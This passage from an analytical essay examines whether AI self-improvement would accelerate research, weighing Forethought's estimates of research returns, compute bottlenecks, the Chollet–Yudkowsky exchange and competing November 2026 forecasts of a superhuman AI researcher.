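The first laboratory is slowing down and the second is speeding up, but their second doublings differ by only 12 days, which ordinary variation in research could easily hide. With a higher λ, the two would diverge much sooner. If λ were 1, the twentieth doubling would take 77 years in the first laboratory and 11 days in the second.

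The formula does not change when the AI reaches human level. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point about its own model, in which progress becomes self-reinforcing when each gain in research ability outweighs the added difficulty, whatever the level of intelligence.

If *r* stayed at 1.2 forever, the second laboratory would go through infinitely many doublings in about eight years. That is impossible, so *r* must eventually fall, and how soon it falls matters as much as its starting value.

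### A 60 per cent chance of acceleration

In the Forethought study that estimated how much room is left for improvement, Davidson and Houlden also estimated what *r* will be when AI can do all AI research. Their median was 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They started from Erdil and colleagues' figure for computer vision and adjusted it five times.

| Reason for the adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
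| Starting figure for computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Methods applied after pretraining improve them further | 4 |
| Computing for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers could no longer look for methods that suit ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| The easier improvements will be gone by about 2030 | 1.2 |

Most of these adjustments are larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1. For example, Davidson and Houlden doubled *r* in the first step as a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggested a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. If they had used 1.7, the final figure would have been about 1.0. They widened the result by a factor of three in each direction and treated all values in that range as equally likely on a logarithmic scale. About 58 per cent of the range lies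 above 1, which gives their roughly 60 per cent chance of acceleration. That probability is a fair summary of their uncertainty but adds no evidence to the estimate of *r*.

They also assumed that *r* falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. Starting from 1.2, *r* drops below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to those limits. Progress would still be fast, but it would accelerate only mildly, peaking at no more than about a third above its starting pace.

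Davidson and Houlden also assumed that such an AI would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. They expected the AI to replace each human researcher with 30 equally able systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They ran many simulations to see how much progress would fit into a short time. We can find out how much of the result comes from compounding by leaving out the feedback and keeping the pace constant after the first jump. Software has supplied about half of recent progress, so fitting three years of total progress into one year requires software to improve six times as fast as before.

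| Progress at the recent rate | Chance in Forethought's simulations | Chance with the first jump alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years' worth within a year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years' worth within a year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years' worth within four months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years' worth within four months | 12% | 0% |

The feedback barely changes the chances over a whole year, because the cases where progress speeds up roughly cancel out those where it slows down. Compounding does matter for the short, extreme bursts. Someone who doubts that *r* is above 1 can therefore still accept most of Forethought's forecast for the first year. To reject that forecast, they would have to dispute the size of the first jump.

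Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, expect more from compounding. They cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, and calculate that the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half if *r* stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress. With an *r* of 1.2 and a λ of 0.3, a tenfold rise would take 66 doublings, or 20 orders of magnitude, which exceeds even Davidson and Houlden's highest estimate of the room for improvement. Acceleration as fast as Chan and colleagues describe therefore requires a higher *r*, a higher λ or both.

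### What people still have to do

All these calculations assume that AI does every part of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the period before that, when some tasks still need a person and a delay in any task delays the others. If people must do a tenth of the work on every project, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to tenfold. More efficient software allows more copies of the AI to run, but only a more capable AI can take over the tasks that people still do.

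This is a problem for the argument about shoddy patches. An AI that removes waste from its own software can run more copies of itself, but the copies are no more capable than the original. To start a feedback loop, the laboratory would have to use the saved computing power to train a better model.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates how close AI self-improvement is to sustaining itself. It calculates that each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capability index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive to keep progress from slowing if laboratories stopped adding chips and staff. Its rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 per cent a point. Over ten points, that would make research 2.4 times as productive, compared with the fourfold increase needed. The paper adds that the figure has been rising, so the process could soon sustain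 itself. But the estimate relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and such reports have been unreliable before.

### When experiments set the pace

Copying an AI researcher doesn't give a laboratory more chips. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and enough chips to run 100 experiments a day. If a million AI researchers replaced the humans, it could still run only 100 a day. The AI researchers could design each experiment more carefully, stop hopeless ones early and learn more from smaller models. In TasteVal, the best model already needed less than half as much chip time as the experts. But if such savings run out, extra thinking stops helping.

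Economists have a standard formula for how well one input can replace another, and Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Davidson, applies it to AI research:

speed of progress = (0.5 × *K*^ρ + 0.5 × *L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

*K* is the computing available for experiments and *L* is the amount of research labour. Both are 1 today, so the speed is also 1. ρ (rho) measures how easily labour can replace computing. If it is below zero, no amount of labour can raise the speed above a certain limit. The table keeps computing fixed and compares unlimited labour with the 900-fold increase that 30 AI systems per researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast, would provide.

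| ρ | Speed with 900 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 5 times | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 10 times | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 17 times | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 30 times | No limit |

Estimates of ρ from the rest of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI used an estimate from American manufacturing, equivalent to ρ = −0.4, and concluded that self-improvement through software alone would stall before efficiency had risen tenfold.

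Davidson thinks a value between −0.2 and 0 is more likely. The economic studies cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, while AI could change it by a factor of thousands. They also measure the effect of more workers rather than cleverer ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best employee. A top speed of 6 would mean that even trillions of superintelligent researchers could make progress no more than six times as fast, which he finds implausible. He accepts that this last argument relies on intuition and that a sceptic could disagree.

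Davidson's most interesting reply is that research depends on experiments, and better algorithms let researchers run more of them on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative. But Davidson says that the number of those the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, and that progress did not slow down. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, but it is not conclusive, because the growth in scale may itself have driven much of that progress, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest.

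In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the effect in AI laboratories. In their main model, labour easily replaces computing, so a shortage of chips would not necessarily stop an explosion. In an alternative model, useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Labour can then hardly replace computing, and a million extra researchers with no extra chips would achieve almost nothing. Neither result is firm, because Whitfill and Wu had little data on computing and wages. Which result is right depends on how often a method that works best in small runs also works best in large ones, and a laboratory could test this.

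Davidson, of Forethought, estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute would grow by at least five orders of magnitude within a year without more hardware. He expects a shortage of computing power to limit progress little at first, but perhaps a great deal after gains of a few orders of magnitude.

*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* argues that an AI may reason 100 to 1,000 times as fast as a person but gains deep new skills only when somebody trains the next model, which takes weeks or months. More efficient training could shorten the wait, but a laboratory that uses a twofold gain to halve training time can't also use it to train a better model. Companies can use the revenue from better AI to buy more chips, which creates another feedback loop, but this one is slower because factories and data centres take years to build.

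### Chollet and the reply from MIRI

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, thought that bottlenecks would keep any self-improving system from improving ever faster. When one part improves, he argued, other parts start to limit the system, just as a faster conveyor belt doesn't speed up a whole factory. He pointed out that science, armies and investments all use earlier gains to make new ones, and claimed that in practice such systems improve at a steady rate or level off.

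In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky objects that the world economy could not have grown exponentially if every bottleneck were permanent. People noticed bottlenecks and found ways around them, or the economy would have "run out of wheat in 1200 CE". He also imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times as fast but who have ordinary computers. He guesses that progress might then be only 50 times as fast, but argues that even this speedup would show that human thinking had been a bottleneck.

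Yudkowsky is right that bottlenecks don't have to stop growth, and Chollet's straight line does not fit the economy. But economic growth of a few per cent a year is poor evidence for an explosion, because it shows that people get round bottlenecks eventually, not that they do so in months. The guess of 50 is also generous, since the formula with equal weights gives a speed of only 32 for 1,000 times the labour, even when ρ is 0 and there is no ceiling. A fiftyfold speed-up from faster brains would be another one-time jump unless those researchers went on to make themselves faster still.

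### Two positions from November 2026

On 10 November 2026, two groups published nearly opposite expectations. One of them, the AI Futures Project, forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, meaning the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect this in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Less than three months earlier, even the most bullish of them gave it only a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

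METR's report on Anthropic changed the forecasters' minds more than anything else. They calculated from it that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in their most aggressive earlier forecast, they had put the chance of that below 4 per cent. Several of their new estimates include no compounding. If the AI's research judgement keeps improving at its recent rate, it reaches the superhuman level between July and September 2027. Extending the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI can do gives late 2027, and extending what staff say about their own productivity gives the middle of 2028. The forecasters' full model, which includes feedback, gives February 2027 when they fit it to the 1.7-fold speed-up, and a later date when they also fit it to the smaller speed-up in May.

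These dates depend heavily on a few months of data from one company, and Lifland and colleagues warn that they published quickly and may have made mistakes. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility.

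Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they take self-improvement seriously enough to set up a programme to measure it. But they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Their main evidence is the trial in which the original authors rejected both of the agents' research papers. They think people and organisations will change more slowly than AI, so even a rapid rise in capability would take time to transform society.

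That last point is compatible with the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher, because an AI could speed up research inside one company while hospitals and courts carried on much as before. The two groups disagree about an earlier step. Lifland and colleagues assume that the recent acceleration, which METR measured mostly on tasks with checkable answers, will carry over to the open-ended work that people still lead, such as choosing questions and judging results. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that this will happen automatically. If they are right, a laboratory could have AI that writes nearly all its code and tunes every kernel, and still have to wait for its human researchers to decide what to try next. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their open-ended trials with each generation of models, and the forecast for 2027 implies that agents should start passing them within months.
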